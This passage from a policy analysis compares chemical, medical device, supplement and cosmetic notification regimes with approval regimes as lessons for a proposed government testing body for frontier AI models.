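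But companies also have a reason to seek an easier standard, and the expiry of the fees in September 2026 gave them a chance to do so. Early that year, Republicans in both chambers released drafts that would renew the fees and change the law.

- The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would change what the EPA must show to find that a new chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The agency would also have to find that the risk is "more likely than not" to occur. On a literal reading, a 30 percent chance that a chemical causes cancer in workers would fall short.
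- The Senate draft would extend the fees by 20 years and substantially change how the EPA reviews new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined", as Borst (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*.

Congress postponed both sets of changes as the midterm elections approached. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending law extended the fees only until 11 December 2026. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) writes that the outgoing Congress could still renew the fees but will probably not make larger changes to TSCA.

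The EPA also faces pressure from people who think it approves too much. In August two advocacy groups sued over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors, according to *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026). A formal finding gives such groups a decision to challenge in court. They had much less to challenge under the old law when the EPA let the 90 days run out.

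### Europe starts with test results

European law had covered the labeling of dangerous chemicals since 1967, under Directive 67/548. A 1979 amendment, which took effect in September 1981, required companies to notify national authorities before selling a new substance. For sales of a metric ton or more a year, the notice had to include a "base set" of test results, including tests of physical properties, short-term toxicity, genetic damage and effects on aquatic life. Authorities could ask for more tests as sales grew.

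As in the United States, a company could go ahead if the authorities did not respond. It could start selling 45 days after it sent a complete notice, and a later amendment extended this to 60 days. European authorities therefore received test results on new substances but had no general power to approve them.

But Europe also exempted chemicals already on sale. Its official inventory listed about 100,000 of them, and over the next two decades companies notified regulators of fewer than 3,000 new ones. The exemption favored old chemicals, because a company that wanted to sell a possibly safer replacement had to pay for tests, while the makers of the old product could keep selling thousands of tons of it untested.

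In 1993 the European Union (EU) began a program to assess existing substances. Authorities had to do most of the work. They chose only about 140 substances as priorities and had finished assessing few of them by 2001. That year the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a White Paper calling for a single system that would cover new and existing substances and make companies responsible for producing the safety data.

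The Commission proposed the law in 2003, and it took effect in June 2007 as REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. It had taken eight years of work and many compromises, according to Schierow (2007), in *Chemical Regulation in the European Union*. REACH has two main routes:

1. **Registration** covers most substances that a company makes or imports in amounts of at least one metric ton a year. The company submits data to the European Chemicals Agency, and the requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tons. Companies had until 2018 to register the last of the existing substances.
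2. **Authorization** covers listed substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. A company has to show that it can adequately control the risks. If it can't, it needs to show that the benefits are greater than the risks and that no suitable alternative exists.

Under REACH, only authorization resembles licensing. A company can begin producing a new substance three weeks after registering it unless the agency objects, and at that point the agency mainly checks that the file is complete. REACH reduced some requirements for new substances while greatly increasing those for existing ones. It therefore extended mandatory testing to many more chemicals but required approval for only a small group.

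The Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025 but missed that date after its internal review board rejected the supporting analysis. In November 2026, EU ministers approved changes that simplify the separate rules on labeling and postpone a revised version of them from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

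### One solvent under four laws

Suppose a company invents a solvent and plans to make 50 metric tons a year. A few weeks of exposure would damage workers' livers, but nobody has tested the solvent, and similar molecules appear harmless.

Under TSCA before 2016, the company tells the EPA that it has no test results. The model's comparison of the solvent with similar chemicals that are harmless gives little cause for concern, so the EPA takes no action. Production begins after 90 days, and the first evidence that the solvent damages the liver may come from the workers.

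Since 2016, TSCA has required the EPA to make a decision on the same notice. If the EPA concludes that it doesn't know enough about the solvent, it must restrict it and can keep it off the market until the company has run a test. The review may well take more than six months. But the law still doesn't require a minimum set of tests for every new chemical, so the EPA could also clear the solvent based on its model.

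Under the European rules before REACH, the base set includes a 28-day animal study, which would probably reveal the liver damage before the first sale. Authorities can then require a warning label and propose limits on use. The company can still start selling after 60 days unless the authorities object to its notice.

At 50 tons a year, REACH also requires a 28-day study and an assessment of how to use the solvent safely. At five tons, it would normally not require the study, although the old European rules did. The solvent would need authorization only if the EU later listed it as a substance of very high concern.

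If the solvent had been on sale since 1975, neither of the older laws would have required notification. REACH would have required the company to register it by 2018. In the United States, the EPA has been able to order tests since 2016, but it would first have to choose this solvent from tens of thousands of existing chemicals.

| Law | Test results the company must provide | Who has to show what | If the authority does not act |
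|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA, before 2016 | Only those it already has | The EPA must show a possible risk or wide exposure | Production begins after 90 days |
| TSCA, since 2016 | Those it already has, plus any the EPA orders | The EPA must make a finding on every new chemical | Production cannot begin |
| EU notification | A base set | The company supplies data; authorities must justify limits | Sales begin after 45 days, later 60 |
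| REACH registration | A set that grows with tonnage | The company must show how to use the substance safely | Production begins after three weeks |
| REACH authorization | Evidence on risks, benefits and alternatives | The company must justify continued use | The use is illegal, but a company that applied in time can continue until a decision |

In this example, the test requirement does more to reveal the danger than the rule for what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. Europe would probably find the liver damage even with sales going ahead automatically, while the United States could miss it even with approval required. The default matters more once someone has found a problem, or suspects one and needs time to investigate.

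An AI tester would start in a better position than the EPA did in 1976, because S.5061 would give the NSA the model itself to test, whereas the EPA got a written description of a chemical. The harder problem would be deciding which models the law covers. Because S.5061 defines a frontier model by its abilities, the government may need test results to prove that it had the right to test a model whose developer had refused access.

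REACH avoids this problem by using tonnage, which a company knows before it runs any tests. In 2005, GAO suggested that the United States similarly require testing once production of a chemical reached a substantial volume. The closest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, which Anthropic's June framework includes in its definition. Both measures are imperfect guides to danger; a small amount of a very toxic chemical, for example, can do great harm. A law could require testing automatically above a set amount of computing power and also let the tester require it for smaller models that look dangerous.

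## Medical devices: the 510(k) route

At first, most new medical devices in the United States faced a weaker rule than drugs. From 1976, a company only had to notify the FDA 90 days before selling one. Congress strengthened this notification law in 1990 by giving the agency the power to block a sale. But the FDA still bases its decision on whether the device is similar enough to one already on sale, and the older device may never have had a safety review of its own.

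### A notice for sorting devices

President Kennedy proposed new laws for both drugs and devices in 1962. After thalidomide, Congress concentrated on the drug bill and promised to deal with devices the following year. The device law took 14 years, as Peter Barton Hutt, a former FDA chief counsel who helped write it, recalled in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010). The delay supports the view that Congress may take a long time to return to whatever it leaves out of a law passed after a disaster.

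Before the law passed, Hutt and other FDA officials listed about 8,000 devices on the market and set up expert panels to classify them, which the agency technically had no authority to do. They wanted to get the attention of the House of Representatives, and they succeeded.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes according to their risks and how well the FDA could manage those risks once a device was on sale.

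| Class | Examples | What the 1976 law planned |
|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressors, elastic bandages | General rules, such as good manufacturing practice |
| II | Powered wheelchairs, most artificial joints | General rules plus an FDA performance standard for each type |
| III | Heart valves, implantable pacemakers | Premarket approval, based on evidence that the particular device is safe and effective |

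Section 510(k) of the amended food and drug law required the 90-day notice, which helped the FDA put each new device in the right class. A device that was "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the 1976 law went into the same class and faced the same rules. Any other new device automatically went into Class III and needed full approval, unless the FDA moved it to a lower class.

For example, a company with a new powered wheelchair in 1978 could point to a similar model from 1975 and start selling. A wheelchair controlled through electrodes in the user's brain would have had no equivalent, so it would have gone into Class III.

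Hutt says Section 510(k) was written "as a reporting obligation". The FDA could object that a device was not equivalent, but the company did not need the agency's agreement before selling it. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) says Congress intended the process as a "short-term expedient" while the FDA classified the devices already in use.

### How the notice became the main way to market

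The FDA was supposed to make the notice less important by classifying the old devices and setting performance standards for those in Class II, but it never finished. Classification took until 1988. About 1,100 types of device went into Class II, but in 20 years the agency issued a performance standard for only one, a monitor for infants who stop breathing, according to MD+DI's *FDA Regulatory Programs*.

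Class III had a similar problem. If a type of device was on sale before 1976, companies did not need full approval for it until the FDA issued a regulation requiring it. Until then, new devices of that type could reach the market with a 510(k) notice, so an external pacemaker could face the same legal test as a bandage.

Congress had not defined substantial equivalence, and the FDA had a practical reason to interpret it generously. Each time the agency decided that a device was not equivalent, it created more work for itself, either a full approval review or a formal reclassification. The Institute of Medicine found that from 1976 to 2009 the agency rejected only 1 to 4 percent of each year's notices on this ground. The FDA also let companies compare a new device with one that had come through 510(k), as long as the chain of comparisons led back to a device from before the 1976 law.

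*Public Accountability and Medical Device Regulation* (Leflar, 1989) argues that the FDA illegally departed from the system Congress designed. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), by the device industry lawyer Shapiro, blames Congress for designing a system that no agency could have run. Both accounts fit the evidence that the FDA was understaffed and found it easier to stretch the lenient route than to use the strict one.

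In fiscal year 2013 the FDA cleared 2,895 devices through 510(k) and gave full approval to 44, or about 66 clearances for each approval. An unofficial tally, *FDA 510(k) Clearances*, implies about 3,200 clearances in 2025.

### The ancestry of a metal hip

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the repeated comparisons behind DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. They found 95 different devices in its ancestry. DePuy had recalled the implant in 2010.

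A simplified chain of this kind might look as follows:

1. A metal hip is on sale before 1976. The FDA classifies hips as a type but does not examine this one.
2. A second company changes the shape of the cup and shows that its hip is equivalent to the first.
3. A third company keeps that cup, changes the ball, and points to a different hip with a similar ball.
4. A fourth company combines parts that resemble those of several earlier hips. The FDA clears the combination, although nobody may have tested it in patients.

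A company can rely on such a chain even if it includes a device that failed. Ardaugh and colleagues note that many of the older devices used in 510(k) comparisons were never assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors had stopped using some of them because of poor results.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of the original hips fail within five years, and that the usual comparison cannot detect a 10 percent rise in the failure rate. If each of ten successive designs has a failure rate 10 percent higher than the one before, every design passes its comparison, but the last fails at a rate of 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 percent, more than double the original rate.

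Metal-on-metal hips were also among the old Class III devices for which the FDA had never required full approval. In May 2011 the agency ordered their makers to study how the implants performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). The FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016, 40 years after the device law.

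Shapiro calls the old Class III devices a transitional problem that has no bearing on how well 510(k) works for Classes I and II. That is a fair point about the law's design, but the transition had lasted 38 years when he wrote, and about two dozen device types were still waiting. Full approval is not a guarantee either. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the paper that traced the hip, warned that it does not always involve a randomized trial, according to UCSF (2013).

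### A veto with the old test

After a long series of investigations, Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which gave the FDA a veto 14 years after the original law. A company now had to wait for an FDA order before selling a device that needed a 510(k) notice, and could no longer go ahead just because the agency hadn't responded.

Congress wrote the FDA's generous idea of equivalence into the statute. A new device must have the same intended use as an older device, called its predicate. It must also either use the same technology or have data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. If the device meets this test, the FDA has to clear it, however poor the predicate is.

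The 1990 law also let companies use almost any legally marketed device as a predicate, without tracing the chain of predicates back to the 1970s. It excluded devices that the FDA or a court had ordered off the market, but companies could still use a device that its maker had withdrawn voluntarily. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

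In 1997 Congress narrowed the review by allowing the FDA to request only the "least burdensome" evidence of equivalence when a device used new technology. This wording closely resembled the clause that had helped defeat the EPA's asbestos ban. Congress also exempted most Class I devices from giving notice.

The FDA nevertheless became more demanding in practice. Early notices could be short descriptions of the new device and the old one, but Shapiro reports that companies now often submit thousands of pages of test data. By 2014 the FDA used a 25-page checklist just to decide whether a notice was complete enough to review. It could pause the review clock to ask for more information, and it requested clinical data for fewer than 10 percent of the notices its main device office reviewed.

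It is hard to tell how much this extra scrutiny has changed the outcome. About 15 percent of the Class II and III notices that the FDA decided from 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and the agency found 99.5 percent of those devices equivalent. That figure leaves out notices that companies withdrew before a decision, perhaps because they expected to fail, so the review may have stopped more devices than the figure suggests.

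An AI law could develop in the same way. Congress might start with an access-only mandate and later let the tester block a release, but only if the new model is more dangerous than those already on sale. Once one company had released a model that can attack water utilities, the tester could not block other models for being equally dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint poses a smaller version of this risk, because it would require a new evaluation only when a model has changed by a specified amount. A company could avoid one by making ten changes that each fall below the threshold. Congress could prevent this by requiring that every change be measured from the last version the government fully tested.

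### What recalls can and cannot show

*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 device recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA placed in its most serious category. The FDA reserves this category for defects that could kill patients or do them serious, permanent harm (National Center for Health Research, *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*). Of the recalled devices, 80 (71 percent) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19 percent) through full approval. Eight were exempt from review, and four were counterfeits.

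An FDA spokeswoman replied that the 80 recalls should be kept in perspective as a small number, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*. Most serious recalls would involve 510(k) devices even if those devices were very safe, simply because there are so many of them. Pilot (2011), in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, estimates that the FDA cleared about 18,500 devices and fully approved 150 in those five years. Combining his totals with the recall counts gives

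80 ÷ 18,500 ≈ 0.4 percent for 510(k)

21 ÷ 150 = 14 percent for full approval

By this measure, the fully approved devices were about 32 times as likely to face a serious recall. But the ratio is rough, because companies may have recalled devices that the FDA had reviewed before 2005. It also doesn't show that 510(k) is the safer process. Full approval is for devices such as heart valves, whose defects can easily be fatal, so a high recall rate would be unsurprising even with excellent reviews. Shapiro makes a similar point in a footnote, although his main text uses the recall rates to argue for 510(k).

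Thirteen of the 80 devices belonged to old Class III types that the FDA had not yet called in for approval. Shapiro argues that these should not count against 510(k), and without them the 510(k) share falls from 71 to 59 percent. Pilot adds that more than half of high-risk recalls involved problems, such as labeling errors and manufacturing faults, that a deeper review before sale could not have prevented.

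Later research has used better denominators. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, matched 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 with the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 6.2 percent of the devices, and 0.3 percent had a recall in the most serious category. Those rates look tolerable, but researchers can't tell how many of the failures a full review would have caught without comparing similar devices that went through different reviews.

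### The recommendation to replace 510(k)

In 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser on health policy, whether 510(k) protected patients and encouraged innovation as well as it could. The institute's committee answered in July 2011 that 510(k) could not become a real safety review as long as clearance depended on similarity to an earlier device. The institute recommended that Congress replace 510(k) and advised the FDA not to spend more of its scarce resources on improving it.

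The committee saw no public health crisis, and said that long use gave at least some confidence in the old Class II devices. But after 35 years and tens of thousands of notices, the FDA's data on devices after sale were still too poor to support firm conclusions about their safety or to design a replacement for the 510(k) route. The committee therefore wanted the FDA to collect better information before Congress changed the law.

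Industry's defenders objected strongly. Pilot found it strange that the committee would scrap a process without naming any unsafe device. Shapiro argued that the committee had relied on an outdated view of the law, because reviewers had been examining safety for decades. Both sides have a point, since reviewers look closely at what is new in a device but generally assume the predicate is safe.

The FDA kept 510(k) and tried to improve it. In January 2011, before the committee reported, the agency announced 25 changes for that year. In 2012 Congress let it move a type of device to another class by issuing an order instead of a full regulation. The FDA then proposed requiring full approval for automated defibrillators in 2013 and for a type of surgical mesh in 2014. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to show that their devices meet FDA performance criteria instead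 of testing them directly against a predicate. This brings back some of the 1976 plan for performance standards, but the legal test is still equivalence.

### Why it lasted

After 35 years, a large industry depended on 510(k). Each clearance gives other companies a new predicate, and the Institute of Medicine notes that the FDA is legally bound by its past decisions unless it rescinds them or removes the device from the market. A company can therefore look up old clearances and estimate what the agency will ask for. Abolishing 510(k) would have taken away that guide and exposed many companies to a much more expensive review. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, at least 225 industry lobbyists worked on device regulation in the second half of 2011, and 107 of them were former federal employees.

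The FDA had its own reasons to keep the process. Requiring full approval for some 3,000 devices a year would have meant almost 70 times as many approvals as in 2013. Since 2002, companies have also paid fees that help fund the reviews. In return, the agency agreed to speed targets, such as finishing at least 90 percent of 510(k) reviews within 90 days. In 2011 it could spend the fees only on reviews, not on monitoring devices after sale, where the committee thought the evidence was weakest.

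The FDA reports that by fiscal year 2025 the fees brought in $420 million and, together with public money, supported 2,048 full-time posts. The fee program expires every five years, which gives Congress a regular chance to change the system. But the FDA negotiates the terms with industry first, and those talks tend to be about how the reviews run. The latest deal, for 2028 to 2032, aims for more consistent reviews, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. A senior FDA official has said the midterm election results are unlikely to affect whether the fees are renewed, RAPS reports in *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

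No single disaster has forced Congress to replace the 510(k) route. Failures of hip implants, surgical mesh and defibrillators each involved one type of device, so the FDA could respond by requiring full approval for that type. This protected future patients from some of the worst products, but it also reduced the pressure to replace the general test.

The process may also have lasted because it often works well enough. Most devices change in small steps, so it makes sense to concentrate on what is new. If a company puts a new coating on a familiar knee implant, a reviewer can ask for evidence about the coating without reopening every question about artificial knees. Companies also tend to choose recent predicates. In a sample of 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014, Shapiro found that the median predicate was less than four and a half years old. He thinks requiring full approval for most devices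 might have stopped the industry from developing, but the committee concluded that nobody had the data to tell whether 510(k) helped or hindered innovation.

This defense applies less well to frontier models. A new knee coating leaves most of the implant unchanged, but a new training run can change many of a model's abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. The 1976 law sensibly required approval for products without a close equivalent, unless the regulator decided otherwise. An AI law could copy that rule, but it would need a narrow definition of equivalence and a tester with enough staff to apply it.

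## Dietary supplements and cosmetics: notification that never became approval

Congress eventually made companies wait for the government's decision before selling new drugs, industrial chemicals and medical devices, all of which began under weaker laws. It has never done this for cosmetics or dietary supplements. Their makers have to tell the FDA more than they used to, but they still don't need its approval.

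### Vitamin buyers against the FDA

In the early 1970s the FDA wanted to limit each over-the-counter vitamin pill to 150 percent of the recommended daily amount. Jukes points out in *Fleecing the Public* that people could still have taken several pills a day. Manufacturers began lobbying Congress as soon as the agency issued its final rules in 1973, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *The FDA, Vitamins, and the Dietary Supplement Industry*. Jukes recalls that the volume of letters from vitamin users deeply impressed many members of Congress.

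Congress responded in April 1976 with the Proxmire Amendment, named after Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat. According to the FDA, it stopped the agency from limiting the strength of vitamins and minerals, or from regulating them as drugs only because they were strong. The amendment was a small part of a bill that mainly funded medical research, as Cannon (1976) explained in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 7988*, a memo to President Ford. Ford could not have vetoed the amendment without also vetoing the research money.

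Manufacturers and customers joined forces again in the early 1990s. In June 1993 the FDA proposed stricter labeling rules and questioned the safety of some herbs and amino acids. Health food stores draped products in black to show customers what they might lose. In a television advertisement, armed agents raided the actor Mel Gibson's home over a bottle of vitamin C.

An FDA official told reporters that the debate was "not about One-a-Day vitamins" and that the agency was worried about products such as medicinal herbs and shark cartilage. *Congress Fails to Halt Curbs on Vitamin Labels*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that critics still feared limits on strength, although the 1976 amendment already ruled out most of them. In February 1994, according to Holmes (1994), a publicist for supplement sellers described their customers as well-off and active in their communities, and warned that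 the FDA was turning them against the Clinton administration. The publicist had an interest in giving that warning, but Congress did pass a new law eight months later.

### Notice without approval

The U.S. *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* requires a company to send the FDA its evidence of safety at least 75 days before selling a product with an ingredient that was not sold in the United States before 15 October 1994. The FDA does not have to reply, and the company can start selling when the 75 days are over. Older ingredients and those already in the food supply in the same chemical form need no notice.

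To remove a supplement, the government has to prove in court that the supplement poses a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury. If the supplement contains a new ingredient, the government only has to prove that there is too little information to expect the product to be safe. The judge decides each issue without deferring to the FDA, much as a judge would under Anthropic's leaked AI bill.

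The act also took supplement ingredients out of the legal category of food additives, which need approval. The FDA had tried to use that category against some supplements, though appeals courts rejected one such attempt in 1993. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, an industry group, says in a fact sheet (2018) that the FDA never had the power to approve supplements before sale. That is broadly true, but the 1994 act removed the FDA's most promising way to get that power.

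According to the same fact sheet, the FDA has turned down about half of the notices it received. If so, the FDA often finds serious gaps in its reviews of these notices. But its objection is only a warning, and if the company sells the product anyway, the government still has to win in court.

### Thirteen years of ephedra

Companies sold ephedra, a plant that contains stimulants related to adrenaline, for weight loss and athletic performance, often mixed with caffeine. It was on the market before October 1994, so nobody had to notify the FDA about it. The case therefore shows how hard it is to remove a product, but provides little evidence about how well the 75-day notice works.

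By 1994 the FDA was receiving reports of heart attacks, strokes and seizures among ephedra users. In June 1997, after receiving more than 800 injury reports, it proposed limiting ephedra's stimulants to 8 milligrams per serving and banning labels that suggested using the supplements for more than seven days. GAO, the congressional auditor, found in 1999 that the dose limit relied on only 13 of the reports. The FDA withdrew most of the proposal in 2000.

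Metabolife, the leading ephedra seller, had told the FDA that it knew of no serious harm to its customers, but in 2002 it admitted having thousands of complaints. GAO later counted 14,684 call records that mentioned a health problem, including reports of 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and five deaths. The records did not prove that ephedra had caused these problems, but the FDA could have investigated years earlier if the company had passed the complaints on.

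In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. The same month, a government-commissioned review by the research organization RAND found that ephedra helped people lose about two pounds a month more than a placebo did, but found no good evidence about longer use. The FDA weighed that small benefit against the risks and issued a ban, which took effect in April 2004.

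A supplement company sued, and in 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the FDA had not proved low doses to be dangerous. An appeals court reversed that decision in August 2006, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007. The FDA took nearly seven years to get from its first proposal to a ban, and three more to secure the ban in court. The government bore the burden of proof throughout, whereas the company that wanted to sell thalidomide could not do so until it had answered the FDA's questions.

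An AI law with only an emergency stop power would put officials in a similar position. Even a year of arguing over a model's dangers would be too long if people were already using it to attack water utilities.

### 100,000 products and 1,316 notices

About 600 manufacturers were selling some 4,000 supplements when the 1994 act passed. The National Academies' *Dietary Supplements* (2005) cites an FDA estimate of more than 29,000 products by about 2000, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2014) puts the number at roughly 55,000 in 2009. The FDA now thinks there may be 100,000. But Long (2024) reports in *Number of unfiled NDIs is hard to pin down in supplement sector* that the agency recorded only 1,316 notices of new ingredients from 1995 to late 2023.

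Most products don't need a notice, since many are new mixtures of old ingredients. In 2019 Steven Tave, who ran the FDA's supplement office, estimated how many notices were missing. He assumed that companies had launched 46,000 products since 1994 and that 10 percent of them needed a notice, for a total of 4,600. The FDA had received about 1,100, so by his estimate more than three quarters were missing. The Council for Responsible Nutrition objected that Tave had no evidence for the 10 percent figure. A former deputy director of the same office thought the true number was probably higher.

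Nobody can settle the argument, because the FDA has no list of the products on sale. There is also no authoritative list of the ingredients sold before October 1994, according to FDA's *New Dietary Ingredients in Dietary Supplements*. Daniells (2026) reports in *NDI notifications* that the agency took until October 2026 to publish final guidance on how to show a new ingredient's identity and safety, and that other parts of the guidance are still unresolved.

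Congress strengthened the law after ephedra. Since December 2007, a 2006 act has required supplement companies to report serious harm to the FDA within 15 business days of learning of it. The agency received 6,307 reports about supplements from 2008 to 2011, or about 1,600 a year, most of them from companies under the new rule. Government researchers later estimated that supplements cause about 23,000 emergency room visits a year in the United States. Many of those visits would not count as serious under the law, and some involve children who found the pills, but the FDA probably still hears about only a small share of the injuries.

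A mandatory product list has proved harder to pass. By March 2024 the FDA had asked Congress for one six years in a row, according to Long's *FDA seeks dietary supplement listing requirement in FY25 budget proposal* (2024). Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, led a failed attempt in 2022, FoodNavigator-USA's *FDA’s 2025 legislative wish list calls for mandatory supplement product listing* (2024) reports. Some companies that had supported a list opposed a Senate committee's version because it would have let the FDA stop sales of products with late or incomplete paperwork, according to Citeline's *No Longer Draft, Senate Mandatory Supplement Registration Bill Gets Flood Of Opposition*.

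An April 2026 House bill would require companies to list every supplement they sell, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Is Your Product Ready to Be Listed?*. Nutritional Outlook reports that the American Herbal Products Association accepts the idea in principle but not the bill. Senator Durbin's third attempt at a listing requirement was still in committee in July, and he retires in January 2027, according to NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026). Trade groups expect the proposal to return after the Democrats' midterm victory, according to Stern's *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms* (2026).

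### Cosmetics after 84 years

The 1938 act gave the FDA a veto over new drugs but let it act against harmful cosmetics only after they were on sale. Most color additives are an exception and now need approval. In the early 1970s the agency set up a voluntary register of cosmetics factories and products.

The weakness of voluntary reporting became clear in 2016, when the FDA learned that a seller knew far more than it did, as had happened with Metabolife. The agency had received 127 complaints about a brand of cleansing conditioner called WEN, mostly about hair loss and irritated scalps. The companies behind WEN had received more than 21,000.

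Congress passed the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act in December 2022 in a large spending bill, after seven years of proposals that several of the biggest cosmetics companies supported. Companies now have to register their factories, list their products, report serious harm and keep evidence of safety, though the smallest are exempt from some of this. The FDA can order a recall and can close a factory by suspending its registration, but it still doesn't approve products.

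By January 2025, companies had listed about 590,000 products under the compulsory system, almost 17 times the roughly 35,000 on the earlier voluntary register. Some of the difference reflects how companies count shades and versions, but the increase supports the argument that voluntary AI testing would leave an incomplete record.

The European Union has gone further, but it doesn't require approval of finished cosmetics either. Since July 2013, every company has had to file a notification in a central EU database before selling a product. A qualified assessor also has to write a safety report before the product is sold.

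| | United States before 2022 | United States since 2022 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product list | Voluntary | Required within 120 days of first sale | Required before first sale |
| Company reports of serious harm | Voluntary | Required | Required |
| Approval of finished products | None | None | None |
| Approval of ingredients | Most color additives | Most color additives | Colorants, preservatives and UV filters |

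The EU bans more than 1,300 substances from cosmetics, while the FDA specifically bans or restricts about a dozen. Notification works better in the EU because inspectors can compare each product with detailed rules about its ingredients. An access-only AI law would have no such rules, so a tester could find a dangerous ability but couldn't say the model broke any standard.

### Self-certified food ingredients

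A federal proposal from August 2026 is a good test of whether a weak notification system can become stricter without a single disaster. Food additives have needed approval since 1958, but the law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). Companies can decide for themselves that a substance qualifies, without telling the FDA. Some have used this exemption to get an ingredient into food and then into supplements without giving the 75-day notice.

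In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending self-certification, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration’s First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations*. The proposed rule is milder. It would require companies to notify the FDA but let them start selling before they did so and continue during the agency's review, as Henderson (2026) explains in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*. Notices for substances already in use would normally need only basic details. A company that sent no notice would not automatically be breaking food safety law, according to the law firm AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026).

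No single disaster led to the proposal. The FDA cites problems ranging from caffeinated alcoholic drinks to palm-leaf plates. Public opinion probably mattered more. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, cites a survey in which over 70 percent of American adults were worried about dangerous chemicals in food. States have also been passing their own disclosure rules and ingredient bans, but CSPI's *This Thanksgiving, Big Food thankful for vetoed food safety law* (2026) reports that New York's governor vetoed a bipartisan food safety bill in November.

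The case gives limited support to the stepping-stone view. Notification is becoming stricter, but FDA officials repeated in October that substances in this category would stay exempt from approval, according to *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026). The stricter notice is also uncertain, since AGG expects a court challenge because the FDA wrote in 2016 that it had no express authority to require these notices. A Senate bill would give the FDA that authority and make unlisted substances unlawful, according to JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS*, but Congress has not passed it.

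### Would AI follow the same path?

Supplement injuries are scattered and hard to trace. Someone whose liver fails may not suspect a supplement, and the doctor may not ask about it. Everyday harm from AI can be just as hard to trace, but a frontier model could also cause one enormous accident, which is unlikely with a herbal pill. This makes a sudden change in the law more likely for AI, although it might come only after the harm.

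People also tend to think of supplements as safe. Congress said in the 1994 act that safety problems with them were "relatively rare". Frontier AI has no such reputation, and some of its developers warn of catastrophe. It could gain one if models pass government tests for several years without a serious accident.

Both are underfunded. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *RFK Jr's food policy priorities need more resources to implement* that the administration's nominee to run the FDA, whose nomination has since been withdrawn, told senators in September that the agency's food program would need more resources to handle the new ingredient notices. As under S.5061, companies have little reason to lobby for that money, because they can sell while the agency catches up. But S.5061 at least includes a register of models, and reformers have failed to get a similar list for supplements.

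The most important similarity may be loyal users. About three quarters of Americans take a supplement at least occasionally, and the campaigns of the 1970s and 1990s worked because people thought the government would take away something they already used. Blocking an AI model before release would probably anger fewer people than recalling one, because the public would never have used it. Under an access-only law, every model gains users before anyone can argue for stopping it. Businesses that build products on freely downloadable models could mobilize their customers to protect their income, as health food stores did. The supplement industry had annual sales of only about $4 billion when it defeated the FDA in 1994.

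## Whether a testing body gains or loses strength over time

Supplement companies kept their weak law partly because millions of customers helped defend it. A government office that tests AI models has no such customers, so its future depends on who else would defend it.

### What theories of policy change predict

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in older fields such as pensions and taxes. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), Paul Pierson describes two ways a policy changes later politics. It gives some people resources, such as money or access to officials, which they organize to keep. It also changes what people know and believe. Social Security does both, since retirees receive a payment every month, know which program it comes from and can vote for politicians who protect it.

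The public can't easily see how it benefits from an AI tester. If the tester helps prevent a cyberattack, the people it protected will probably never know. The clearest beneficiaries are developers, which get expert testing at public expense, and operators of critical infrastructure, which get early warnings. Both have reason to support a tester that gives advice, but developers have much less reason to support one that seeks the power to block releases. The tester's findings could win it wider support, but only if it publishes them.

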